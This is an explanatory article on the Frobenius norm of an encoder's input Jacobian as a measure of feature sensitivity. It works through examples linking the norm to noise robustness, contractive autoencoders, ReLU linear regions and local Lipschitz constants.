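# The Frobenius Norm of an Encoder's Input Jacobian as a Measure of Feature Sensitivity

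## Encoders, derivatives and matrix norms

In machine learning, an encoder is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers, its features. The Frobenius norm of an encoder's input Jacobian measures how far those features move when the input changes a little. When noise too faint to see changes a photograph, an encoder may return almost the same features as before or quite different ones. Researchers add the norm to training objectives when they want steadier features, and they compute it on trained networks to find out what the features respond to. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and the Frobenius norm is a matrix norm, which condenses that table into one number.

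### Encoders and what sits on top of them

An encoder f takes an input x with d components and returns a vector f(x) of p features, the representation of x. The *Linear Algebra* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* uses greyscale images of clothing that are 28 by 28 pixels. Each image has d = 784 components when flattened into a list. The encoder's designer chooses the number of features p.

The first half of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input, is one example. Charte, Charte and colleagues (2018), in *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion*, describe an autoencoder as two functions applied in sequence. The encoder f maps x to the features, and the decoder g maps the features back to a reconstruction with the same dimension as x. If p is smaller than d, the network must learn a more compact description of the input. If p is at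 least as large as d, the designer must add another restriction, because the network could otherwise copy the input through. The decoder provides a way to test the features during training, because the reconstruction is wrong when they have lost information about the input. People who only want the features often keep f after training and drop g.

A pretrained vision model without its classifier is another example. In a network trained to sort photographs into classes, the last layer, or classifier head, computes one score per class from the features, usually as a weighted sum. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Everything below the head is an encoder, which others can reuse for a different task with a new head. The idea is old. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, treated a trained network as a preprocessor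 whose feature vector a classical statistical method could process further. Removing one more layer from the same network gives a different encoder, with different features and a different Jacobian.

### The input Jacobian

A toy encoder with two input components and two features is enough to show the calculus:

h₁ = x₁³  and  h₂ = x₁⁴x₂⁵

At the input (1, 1) both features equal 1. Hold x₂ fixed and nudge x₁. The first feature then changes at the rate 3x₁² = 3, and the second at the rate 4x₁³x₂⁵ = 4. Now hold x₁ fixed and nudge x₂: the first feature stays where it is, and the second changes at the rate 5x₁⁴x₂⁴ = 5. These four rates are the partial derivatives of the features. The partial derivative ∂h_j/∂x_i is the rate at which feature j changes when input component i alone changes. The input Jacobian J(x) is the table of all of them, with one row per feature and one column per input component:

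```
J(1, 1) =  | 3   0 |
           | 4   5 |
```

Each row is the gradient of one feature. The second row, (4, 5), lists how strongly each input component affects h₂. For image inputs, a row has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture of the pixels that matter to that feature. Each column is the effect of one input component on the whole representation: raising x₁ by a small amount ε changes the two features by about 3ε and 4ε. Parr and Howard (2018), in *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning*, use the same layout and warn that many papers and programs use its transpose, with rows and columns swapped. The choice of layout matters when multiplying matrices, but it changes neither of the norms below.

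When all input components change at once, by a vector δ, the Jacobian adds up their effects:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

This is the first-order approximation. For δ = (0.01, 0.01), it predicts that the toy features move by 0.03 and 0.09, and they actually move by about 0.0303 and 0.0937. With a δ one tenth as long, the predictions are 0.003 and 0.009, and the errors are about a hundred times smaller. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) builds on the general definition behind this behaviour, in which the derivative is the linear map whose error, divided by the length of δ, goes to zero as δ shrinks. How small δ must be for the approximation to be accurate depends on how sharply the encoder curves near x, which cannot be determined from the Jacobian at x alone.

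The Jacobian also describes the encoder at a single input. At (0.5, 1) the rows of the toy encoder's Jacobian are (0.75, 0) and (0.5, 0.3125), so the encoder responds far more weakly there. Only a linear encoder, f(x) = Wx + b with weight matrix W and offset vector b, has the same Jacobian, W, at every input.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, so its Jacobian is piecewise constant, as Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) note in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*. Within a region, the first-order approximation is exact. The derivative may not exist where two regions meet, but real inputs rarely fall exactly on a boundary.

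For a more realistic case, take the one-layer encoder that Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, used. It computes f(x) = s(Wx + b), where s is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives each entry of its Jacobian as

∂h_j/∂x_i = h_j(1 − h_j)W_ji

An entry is small if the weight W_ji is small, or if the feature h_j is close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. With the 1000 features they used and 784 pixels, the table has 784,000 entries for each input image. That is too many to read one by one, so we want a single number that summarizes them.

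### Singular values and the two norms

How far the features move depends on the direction of δ as well as on its length. In the toy example, take every possible δ of length 1, which together form a circle, and multiply each by J. The results form an ellipse. (Length 1 is only for convenience: J is linear, so a change one thousandth as long gives an ellipse one thousandth the size.) The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches the circle, or in higher dimensions the sphere, along the axes of the resulting ellipse, as lecture notes from the National University of Singapore (2023) explain. The convention is to list them from the largest down, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

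For a 2-by-2 matrix one can find them by hand. The squared length of Jv, for a unit vector v, is vᵀJᵀJv, and so the stretching factors depend only on the matrix JᵀJ. The recipe, in the University of Illinois' *Singular Value Decomposition* notes, is to compute the eigenvalues of JᵀJ and take their square roots. Here

```
JᵀJ =  | 3²+4²      3·0+4·5 |  =  | 25   20 |
       | 0·3+5·4    0²+5²   |     | 20   25 |
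```

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (45, 45), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 45. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (5, −5), so the other eigenvalue is 5. The singular values are therefore σ₁ = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ₂ = √5 ≈ 2.24. We can check σ₁ directly, since J sends (1, 1), of length √2, to (3, 9), of length √90, and the ratio of the lengths is √45.

The spectral norm of J is the largest singular value, here 6.71. Equivalently, it is the greatest length that Jv can have when v has length 1, which is how the University of Utah's *Lecture 18* defines it. It answers a worst-case question about small changes at one input. (The counterpart for a whole region of inputs is a Lipschitz constant.)

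The Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the example the squares add up to 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50, so the squared norm is 50 and the norm itself about 7.07. The squared singular values also add up to 50, since 45 + 5 = 50, and this is no accident. The diagonal of JᵀJ holds the sum of squares of each column of J, so the diagonal adds up to the squared Frobenius norm, and the diagonal of any square matrix adds up to the sum of its eigenvalues. In general, then,

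‖J‖_F² = Σ_j Σ_i (∂h_j/∂x_i)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

The left-hand sum runs over features and input components, while the right-hand sum runs over directions and can show differences in sensitivity that the left-hand sum hides. Both columns of the toy Jacobian have length 5, so changing either input component alone by the same amount moves the features equally far. Testing the components one at a time would therefore miss that raising both together moves the features three times as far as raising one and lowering the other by the same amount.

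The spectral norm depends only on the most responsive direction, whereas the Frobenius norm depends on all of them. If σ₂ were zero, the spectral norm would still be 6.71, but the squared Frobenius norm would fall from 50 to 45. If σ₂ were as large as σ₁, the spectral norm would again be unchanged, but the squared Frobenius norm would rise to 90.

The same principles apply to larger encoders. *Singular value decomposition*, a textbook chapter by Driscoll and Braun, states that every matrix has singular values and that the matrix determines them uniquely. Only the directions that go with them can be ambiguous. A p-by-d matrix has as many singular values as the smaller of p and d. The Jacobian of an encoder from 784 pixels to 100 features therefore has 100 singular values at each input, some possibly zero. There are also at least 684 mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change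 to the image leaves every feature unchanged to first order. These counts follow from the shape of the matrix alone, so they hold even before training.

### Where the measure comes from

Researchers were shrinking input derivatives well before anyone applied the idea to encoders. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, trained networks to read characters and added a second term to the usual training loss, a function of the Jacobian. Their reason, which Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, put in general terms, was that a network should carry over from training examples to new ones more easily if small changes of the input do not change its outputs. In the form that Etmann gives, the method minimises

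loss + λ‖∇ₓ loss‖²

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The name double backpropagation refers to the two passes of differentiation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes the first pass as computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second as computing the gradient of the penalty with respect to the network's weights. Drucker and Le Cun had to work out these derivatives by hand and, as Varga and colleagues recount, could only try the method on networks of a few layers. Others later rediscovered it several times, often without knowing of the earlier work.

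This penalty is related to the Frobenius norm but differs from it. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, Varga and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss equals Jᵀ(q − y), where J is now the Jacobian of the class scores, q is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The penalty therefore measures the Jacobian along only one combination of outputs. When the network is confident and correct, q − y is close to zero, so the gradient of the loss is small even if the scores respond strongly to the input.

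The full sum of squared derivatives came from a different line of work, on adding random noise to the inputs during training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered small noise that has mean zero and variance η² in each input component and is uncorrelated between components. He expanded the network's outputs y_k around the clean input, substituted this into the squared error and averaged over the noise. The terms linear in the noise average to zero. Of the terms proportional to η², one contains the squared first derivatives of the outputs, and another multiplies second derivatives by the difference between output and target.

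Webb had already published this much in 1993. Bishop's step was to observe that, where the total error is at its minimum, the outputs differ from the average target only by an amount of order η², so the term with second derivatives drops out at that order. What remains of the noise is η² times

½ ∫ Σ_k Σ_i (∂y_k/∂x_i)² p(x) dx

where p(x) is the density of the inputs. This is half the squared Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian, averaged over the data. The argument needs small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to reach the average target.

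Bishop's Jacobian is that of a network's final outputs. In 2011, Rifai and colleagues applied the measure to the encoder instead. They were training autoencoders to reuse the encoder as the lower part of a classifier, with a new output layer on top. *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* (Rifai, Muller and colleagues, 2011) states their working hypothesis that a good representation of a likely input should stay rather stable under tiny perturbations of that input. By Bishop's argument, training an autoencoder on noisy inputs penalises the Jacobian of the reconstruction g(f(x)), which by the chain rule is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's. This encourages stable features only indirectly, because the product can also be small when the decoder shrinks differences that are still present in the features. The classifier does not use the decoder, so it does not benefit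 from stability that the decoder provides.

"Contractive Auto-Encoders: Explicit Invariance During Feature Extraction" introduces the contractive autoencoder, which penalises the encoder's Jacobian, and calls the penalised quantity the representation's sensitivity to its input. The paper's text measures sensitivity by the Frobenius norm, but the equation beside it uses the square, ‖J(x)‖_F², which is the more usual meaning of sensitivity in what follows. Both measures rank two encoders the same way at a single input, but their averages over several inputs can rank them differently. For example, an encoder with norms 3 and 3 at two images has a higher average norm than one with norms 0 and 5 (3 against 2.5), but a lower average square (9 against 12.5), because squaring gives more weight to the inputs where the features change most.

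## What the squared norm measures at one input

If you add faint random noise to an input, the average squared distance the features move is the squared Frobenius norm times the variance of the noise.

### From noise to the squared norm

Take one input x and add a random vector δ to it. Suppose that each component of δ has mean zero and variance σ², and that different components are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix of δ is then σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. (σ without a subscript is the standard deviation of the noise. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on keep their subscripts.)

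To first order the features move by Jδ. Write J_ji for ∂h_j/∂x_i. The squared distance they move is

‖Jδ‖² = Σ_j (Σ_i J_ji δ_i)² = Σ_j Σ_i Σ_k J_ji J_jk δ_i δ_k

Now average over the noise, which we write as E. The entries of J are fixed numbers, so only the product δ_iδ_k is random. It averages to σ² when i and k are the same component and to zero when they differ. All the cross terms vanish, which leaves

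E‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² Σ_j Σ_i J_ji² = σ²‖J(x)‖_F²

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) use this derivation in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* to justify treating the Frobenius norm as a measure of average-case sensitivity, although they take the Jacobian of a classifier's output probabilities.

The toy encoder from the previous section has a squared norm of 50 at the input (1, 1). With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the expected squared displacement is 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005. Its square root, the root-mean-square displacement, is about 0.071.

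The derivation does not require Gaussian noise. Independently adding or subtracting σ in each component with equal probability gives the same answer. The mean must be zero, because a constant offset μ would add ‖Jμ‖² to the result.

The assumption that components are uncorrelated is often wrong for real disturbances. When the light changes in a photograph, for example, neighbouring pixels brighten or darken together. For zero-mean noise with a general covariance matrix Σ (a matrix here, not a sum), the same steps give

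E‖Jδ‖² = E tr(Jδδᵀ Jᵀ) = tr(JΣJᵀ)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Suppose the two components of the toy input have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ. The expected squared displacement is then σ²(50 + 40ρ). That is 86σ² for a correlation of 0.9 and 14σ² for a correlation of −0.9, even though each component on its own is exactly as noisy in both cases.

Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, argues that σ²I is the only covariance for which reducing the displacement amounts to reducing ‖J‖_F². He states this in terms of which encoder minimises each quantity, which requires some restriction on the encoder, because a constant encoder minimises both under any noise. The claim is easy to check for the quantities themselves. An encoder with a single feature whose gradient is v has an expected squared displacement of vᵀΣv, which is the same multiple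 of ‖v‖² for every v only if Σ is a multiple of I.

Some experiments fix the length of the perturbation at ε and pick only its direction at random. The squares of the d components then add up to ε², and by symmetry each averages ε²/d. The components are also uncorrelated, since flipping the sign of one of them gives an equally likely direction. The expected squared displacement is therefore

ε²‖J‖_F² / d

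For the toy encoder and ε = 0.01, the root-mean-square displacement is 0.05. The most responsive direction gives 0.067 and the least responsive gives 0.022. The largest displacement can exceed the root-mean-square by a much greater factor when the input has many components. If an encoder of 784-pixel images responds to only one direction, a step in that direction moves the features √784 = 28 times as far as the root-mean-square displacement for random steps of the same length. An average over random noise can therefore greatly understate the effect of a worst-case perturbation.

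### Three ways to read the number

In the first reading, the squared norm is the sum of the squared lengths of the rows of J, which are the features' gradients. Comparing these terms makes it easy to find the features that react most. In the toy example, h₁ contributes 9 and h₂ contributes 41, so h₂ accounts for 82% of the expected squared displacement.

The sum over features does not show whether the gradients overlap. Two features that both have the gradient (4, 5) give a squared norm of 82, and so do two features with the perpendicular gradients (4, 5) and (5, −4). In the first case the encoder does not respond to changes along (5, −4), while in the second it responds equally to changes in every direction.

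The squared singular values are 82 and 0 for the overlapping pair and 41 and 41 for the perpendicular one. Noise with covariance σ²I has variance σ² along every direction, so each singular direction of J contributes σ² times its squared singular value to the expected squared displacement. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) uses the singular value decomposition to rank input directions by how sensitive a representation is to them.

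The last reading concerns distances. The squared distance between the features of x and those of x + δ is approximately δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ, which for the toy encoder is

25δ₁² + 40δ₁δ₂ + 25δ₂²

The ordinary squared distance between the two inputs is δ₁² + δ₂², while the matrix JᵀJ measures how far apart the encoder maps nearby inputs. Geometers call JᵀJ the pull-back metric, because it carries distances in the feature space back to the input space. Its trace is 25 + 25 = 50, again the squared Frobenius norm. The trace stays the same when we rotate the axes, so the squared lengths of Jv over any d perpendicular unit vectors v add up to ‖J‖_F².

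Liang, Turkeš and colleagues (2023), in *Pull-back Geometry of Persistent Homology Encodings*, apply this metric to persistent homology, a non-neural encoder that describes a cloud of points by features such as its separate pieces and its holes. They represent a variation, such as shifting or stretching the cloud, by a direction v at each input, and average the length ‖Jv‖ over the data. An average close to zero is evidence that the encoding can't detect that variation. If you know which change matters, ‖Jv‖ measures sensitivity to it more directly than the Frobenius norm, which combines that direction with all the others.

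### A sigmoid encoder worked by hand

Recall that the Jacobian of the one-layer sigmoid encoder has the entries h_j(1 − h_j)W_ji. The slope h_j(1 − h_j) is the same for every input component, so when we square the entries and add them up it comes out of the inner sum:

‖J(x)‖_F² = Σ_j (h_j(1 − h_j))² ‖w_j‖²

Here w_j is row j of W. With 1000 features and 784 pixels, the formula requires 1000 slopes and 1000 row lengths instead of 784,000 derivatives, and the row lengths don't depend on the image. *Representation Learning* points out that estimating sensitivity in all directions from noisy copies of an input would take about as many copies as the input has components.

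Suppose an encoder has two input components and two features with weight rows (3, 4) and (0, 1). At some input x, the pre-activations w_j·x + b_j that enter the sigmoid are 0 and 4.

| Feature | Weight row | ‖w_j‖² | Pre-activation | h_j | Slope h_j(1 − h_j) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 25 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 1.5625 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 0.0003 |

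The total is about 1.563, and nearly all of it comes from the first feature. Noise of standard deviation 0.01 therefore moves the features by a root-mean-square distance of 0.01 × √1.563 ≈ 0.0125.

The second feature contributes about 5000 times less than the first. The norm of its weight row is a fifth as large, which accounts for a factor of 25. It is also saturated, meaning it lies on the flat part of the sigmoid, which accounts for a further factor of about 200. Either small weights or saturation alone would make a feature's contribution small. The second feature would contribute 0.0625 if its pre-activation were 0, and the first would contribute only 0.0078 at a pre-activation of 4, even with its larger weights.

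A linear encoder can't saturate. The squared norm of its Jacobian is the sum of its squared weights, so, as Rifai and colleagues note, penalising the norm is the same as weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights. According to *Representation Learning*, when a sigmoid encoder is trained with the contractive penalty, most of its features saturate near 0 or 1 at any given input, and a few unsaturated ones respond to small changes.

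The squared norm also depends on the squashing function. *Contractive De-noising Auto-encoder* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2013) gives the corresponding formula for tanh, an S-shaped function with values from −1 to 1 and slope (1 + h_j)(1 − h_j). At a pre-activation of 0 this slope is 1, compared with 0.25 for the sigmoid, so the first feature would contribute 25 instead of 1.5625 with the same weights.

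### ReLU networks and linear regions

A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when its pre-activation is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a one-layer ReLU encoder, the squared norm is therefore the sum of ‖w_j‖² over the units with positive pre-activations. A large pre-activation doesn't flatten the response as it does in a sigmoid.

With the same weight rows, (3, 4) and (0, 1), and pre-activations of 0.1 and 4, both units are active and the squared norm is 25 + 1 = 26. Moving the input by 0.04 in the direction opposite to (3, 4) lowers the first pre-activation to −0.1, which switches that unit off and reduces the squared norm to 1. The features hardly change, since the first goes from 0.1 to 0. The Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps at the border between two linear regions, even though the network's output is continuous there.

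In a deeper ReLU network, J is the product of the layers' weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero. It stays constant as long as no unit switches on or off. Novak and colleagues use this to detect when an input crosses into a new region. They code each unit as 0 or 1 and join the codes into one string, so any change in the string marks a crossing.

They then count the crossings along closed paths through the input space. The count is a rough substitute for curvature, which in a piecewise linear network is the total change of the Jacobian along the path. Counting avoids the heavy computation of finding the Jacobian at every step, but it weights every crossing equally, whether J changes a little or a lot.

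Fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits had fewer crossings near the training images than elsewhere along the path. Plots of the borders in a two-dimensional slice of the input space, made before and after training, also showed that the training points ended up where borders are sparse. This supports using the noise formula near training images, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular image is far from a border.

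### Where the approximation fails

For the toy encoder at (1, 1) we can compare the prediction with the exact answer. With Gaussian noise, the expected squared displacement is

50σ² + 1989σ⁴ + smaller terms

The first term is the prediction from the Jacobian, and the rest comes from curvature. The exact value is 0.4% larger than the prediction at σ = 0.01 and 46% larger at σ = 0.1.

Rajput likewise puts the error at order σ⁴, for encoders whose Jacobian changes at a limited rate. Suppose J changes by at most β per unit of distance, measured in the spectral norm. The part of the feature displacement that the first-order approximation neglects is then at most β‖δ‖²/2 long. For Gaussian noise in d components its root mean square is at most about βσ²d/2, whereas the predicted displacement is σ‖J‖_F. The prediction is therefore safe if

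σ is much smaller than 2‖J‖_F / (βd)

This range is guaranteed even in the worst case, and the formula often works well beyond it. For a fixed β, the range shrinks as ‖J‖_F decreases, so curvature dominates at smaller input changes when an encoder's first derivatives are very small.

A saturated feature can change far more over a short step than its derivative predicts. The second sigmoid feature above, with weights (0, 1) and pre-activation 4, contributes 0.00031 to the squared norm. A feature with weights (30, 40) and pre-activation 8 contributes almost the same amount, 0.00028. A step of length 0.16 in the direction that lowers each feature fastest reduces the one with smaller weights by about 0.003, as its derivative predicts. The one with larger weights falls from 0.9997 to 0.5, nearly 200 times as far as predicted, because its weights are large enough for this short step to move it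 from the flat part of the sigmoid to the steepest point.

ReLU networks have no limit β because J jumps at the borders, so the prediction's accuracy depends on how often the noise crosses one. In the ReLU example with pre-activations 0.1 and 4, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 rarely switches the first unit off, and the predicted squared displacement is only about 4% too high. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 switches it off about 42% of the time, and the prediction is 0.26 while the true value is about 0.14. With the same noise on the other side of the border, where the first pre-activation is −0.1, the prediction is 0.01 and the true value is about 0.10. The squared norms at these two inputs differ by a factor of 26, but the true squared displacements at this noise level differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

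If the encoder is fed noisy copies of the input and the average squared displacement divided by σ² stays the same as σ changes, the noise is probably small enough for the noise formula to hold. In *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, An, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured displacement directly alongside an estimate from the Jacobian. Their world models encode images of a scene and predict how the encoding will change under a series of actions. The noise formula applies to the encoder and predictor together, with the product of their Jacobians in place of J. In all four control tasks, sensitivity was lower by both methods in the model trained on noisy images than in the one trained without noise. The methods can agree on this ranking but differ on the size of the displacement, and An and colleagues claim a link between the two methods' results only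 near the inputs they evaluated.

### Penalising the change of the Jacobian

The contractive penalty in its original form has the same blind spot. It rewards a small Jacobian at the training inputs and ignores what happens a short distance away. Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011), in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, added another term to discourage sudden changes. In the form that *Representation Learning* gives, training minimises

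reconstruction error + λ‖J(x)‖_F² + γ E‖J(x) − J(x + δ)‖_F²

where δ is Gaussian noise with covariance σ²I, and λ and γ set the weights of the two penalties. The new term compares the Jacobian at the training input with the Jacobian at a noisy copy of it.

When the noise is small, we can apply the derivation at the start of this section to J. To first order, each entry of J changes by its derivatives times δ, so the average squared change is σ² times the sum of all squared second derivatives of the features. These second derivatives make up the encoder's Hessian. With 1000 features and 784 pixels, there are about 615 million of them per image, so computing them all is impractical. Comparing Jacobians at a few noisy copies of the image avoids this. With larger noise, the comparison also depends on derivatives beyond the second.

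The original penalty is nearly the same for the two saturated sigmoid features, but the extra term differs greatly. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average squared change of the gradient is about 0.000003 for the feature with weights (0, 1) and roughly 10 for the one with weights (30, 40). Training with the extra term would therefore strongly discourage the second feature's combination of large weights and saturation.

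For ReLU encoders, the noise has to be large enough to reach the border of a linear region. The second derivatives are zero inside each region, so a penalty on the Hessian at the training input would have no effect. *Deep Autoencoders* (2020) describes the second-order penalty for these encoders as the Frobenius norm of the difference between the Jacobians of neighbouring regions. In the ReLU example, the two Jacobians differ only in the row (3, 4), so the squared norm of their difference is 25.

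Rifai and colleagues report that the extra term gave better starting weights for deep classifiers than earlier methods, with record results on several data sets. They say it extends robustness further from the training samples, though how far depends on the noise level used in training. The term is an average over random noise, so a sharp change of J along a single direction may add little to it.

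## From one point to a local Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian at an input describes how the encoder responds to very small changes in that input. A guarantee about larger changes, such as one that covers every image within distance 0.5 of a photograph, depends on the encoder's maximum steepness in that region, which the Lipschitz constant measures.

### The steepest point in a region

Let Z be a region of the input space, and let L be a number for which

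‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖  for all inputs a and b in Z

The smallest such L is the local Lipschitz constant of f on Z, as Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) define it in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*. If Z contains every possible input, it is the global Lipschitz constant. Z is often a ball, meaning all inputs within some radius of a chosen one. Enlarging Z adds more pairs of inputs, so it can raise the constant but never lower it. The toy encoder with features x₁³ and x₁⁴x₂⁵ has a local constant on every ball but no global one, because its derivatives grow without limit.

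For a differentiable encoder, the local constant on a convex region equals the largest spectral norm that J takes there (strictly, the supremum, since J may only approach it). A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. To prove the claim, move from a to b along x(t) = a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule the features change at the rate J(x(t))(b − a), so

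f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ J(x(t))(b − a) dt

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths, and J cannot stretch b − a by more than its spectral norm. Writing S for the supremum of σ₁ over Z, we get

‖f(b) − f(a)‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ σ₁(x(t)) dt · ‖b − a‖ ≤ S‖b − a‖

The local constant is therefore at most S, and it is also at least S. At any x inside Z, a step of length t in the direction that J(x) stretches most moves the features by tσ₁(x), up to an error that vanishes relative to t as t shrinks. Any L that satisfies the definition must then be at least σ₁(x) for every such x, and so at least S.

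*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this result for functions with a single output. The proof above works for any number of features, but it requires the segment to stay inside Z. For example, suppose Z is a ring of inner radius 1 with a narrow slit cut through it, and the only feature is the angle around the ring. The slope never exceeds 1, but two inputs on opposite sides of the slit can be almost touching while their angles differ by nearly 2π.

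For ReLU networks, J does not exist at the borders between linear regions, so the proof needs a small change. A segment crosses only finitely many linear regions, so we can apply the argument to each piece and add up the results. S is then the largest spectral norm among the linear regions that overlap Z. If a segment runs along a border, we can shift it slightly, because f is continuous. Luo and colleagues instead use the Clarke subdifferential, which at a border consists of all weighted averages of the neighbouring Jacobians. The spectral norm of an average is never larger than the largest spectral norm among the matrices averaged, so this gives the same S. Their lemma assumes a convex function, but the segment argument does not, so it also applies to ReLU networks that are not convex.

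For a ReLU encoder with weight rows (3, 4) and (0, 1), the local Lipschitz constant can change abruptly with the radius of the ball. The Jacobian's spectral norm is about 5.06 where both units are active and 1 where only the second is. At an input where the first pre-activation is −0.1 and the second is 4, the boundary where the first unit becomes active is 0.1/5 = 0.02 away. The local constant is therefore 1 on balls around that input with radius up to 0.02, and about 5.06 on any larger ball.

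### Rank and stable rank

The Lipschitz constant depends on the spectral norm, so we need to know how far the Frobenius norm can differ from it. Let r be the rank of J, the number of its nonzero singular values. Each of the r squared singular values is at most σ₁², and one of them equals it, so

σ₁² ≤ σ₁² + … + σ_r² ≤ rσ₁²

Taking square roots gives

σ₁ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r · σ₁

The spectral and Frobenius norms of J are equal if J has only one nonzero singular value, and the Frobenius norm is √r times the spectral norm if all r singular values are equal. For the toy encoder at (1, 1), the spectral norm is 6.71, the Frobenius norm is 7.07, and √r times the spectral norm is 9.49.

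The rank is a crude guide to where between these limits a Jacobian lies, because a singular value of 0.1 counts as much as one of 10. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.1 has rank 100, although nearly all of its squared norm comes from one direction. The stable rank,

‖J‖_F² / σ₁²

takes the sizes into account. It lies between 1 and r, and for this matrix it is 1.01. For the toy encoder it is 50/45, or about 1.1.

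Suppose two encoders have 100 input components each, and their Jacobians have the same squared Frobenius norm, 100. One Jacobian has a single nonzero singular value of 10, and the other has a hundred singular values of 1, so their stable ranks are 1 and 100. For a perturbation of length 1 in a random direction, the expected squared displacement of the features is ‖J‖_F²/d = 100/100 = 1 for both encoders, so the root-mean-square displacement is also 1. But the worst perturbation of length 1 moves the first encoder's features by 10 and the second's by only 1.

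Random testing would probably never find the first encoder's worst case. The encoder responds to only one direction, and the displacement is 10 times the perturbation's component along it. In 100 dimensions that component is usually small, and only about one random direction in ten million moves the features at least half as far as the worst one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a general form of this fact in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. The probability that a random unit vector in n dimensions has a component of size t or more along a fixed direction is at most 2exp(−cnt²), where c is a constant. They want to estimate a matrix's largest eigenvalue by trying random vectors, but the matrix has one row and column per pixel, so a random vector is very unlikely to align with the right direction. They therefore use a smaller matrix with the same largest eigenvalue, which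 has one row and column per class.

The stable rank determines how much worse the worst case is. For perturbations of length ε, the greatest displacement is εσ₁ and the root-mean-square displacement is ε‖J‖_F/√d, so

worst / typical = √d · σ₁ / ‖J‖_F = √(d / stable rank)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 components. If we assume a stable rank of 25, the ratio is √6021, or about 78. With a stable rank of 1, it would be 388. The stable rank cannot exceed the number of features, so an encoder with 1000 features has a ratio of at least √150.5 ≈ 12 wherever its Jacobian is not zero, however it was trained. A ratio this large allows for adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes that an attacker chooses to move the features as far as possible.

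### A steep slope nearby

Even the exact spectral norm at x gives no upper bound for the region around x. Take a more extreme version of the saturated feature with large weights from the previous section, an encoder with one input component and one feature,

f(x) = s(200(x − 0.1))

where s is the logistic sigmoid. At x = 0 the pre-activation is −20 and the slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. At x = 0.1 the pre-activation is 0 and the slope is 200 × ¼ = 50. (Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is ¼ and correct a published value of 1, which would have given 200 here.) The local constant is therefore 0.009 within radius 0.05 of x = 0, about 21 within radius 0.09, and 50 within radius 0.2.

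If J changes by at most β per unit of distance, the local constant on a ball of radius r is at most σ₁(x) + βr. For this encoder β is about 3850, so the bound at radius 0.2 is 770, which is valid but 15 times too large. The bound also replaces one worst-case quantity with another, since β has to hold throughout the ball.

From below we can say a little more. For any region with x in its interior,

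L ≥ σ₁(x) ≥ ‖J(x)‖_F / √r

If you don't know the rank r, you have to replace it with its largest possible value, the smaller of p and d. For the two encoders with squared norm 100, this gives a lower bound of 10/√100 = 1. The bound is exact for the encoder with a hundred equal singular values and ten times too low for the other. So ‖J(x)‖_F alone gives no upper bound on the local constant, and without the rank, its lower bound can be loose.

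The two quantities are easy to confuse because some researchers use the word "Lipschitz" for both. Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, train networks to predict the rate of change of a physical system, which a numerical solver then follows through time. One of the methods that they compare penalises the squared Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian at the training states, and they label it "Lipschitz". Their theoretical bound on the error of the simulated path after time t is

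(e / L)(exp(Lt) − 1)

where e is the largest error in the predicted rate of change and L is the network's Lipschitz constant. L appears in an exponent, so underestimating it badly would make the bound worthless. A small penalty at the training states does not show that L is small between them.

### Certified bounds

Measuring the slope at more inputs still gives only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, because they may not include the steepest point. Luo and colleagues describe using gradient ascent to look for the largest gradient norm, but that search may also miss the steepest point. Contraction curves, which compare distances between sampled inputs with distances between their features, give only a lower bound too. A certified upper bound is a number that the ratio of feature distance to input distance provably cannot exceed for any pair of inputs in the region. Finding the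 smallest such bound exactly is NP-hard, so for large networks researchers accept one that may be too high.

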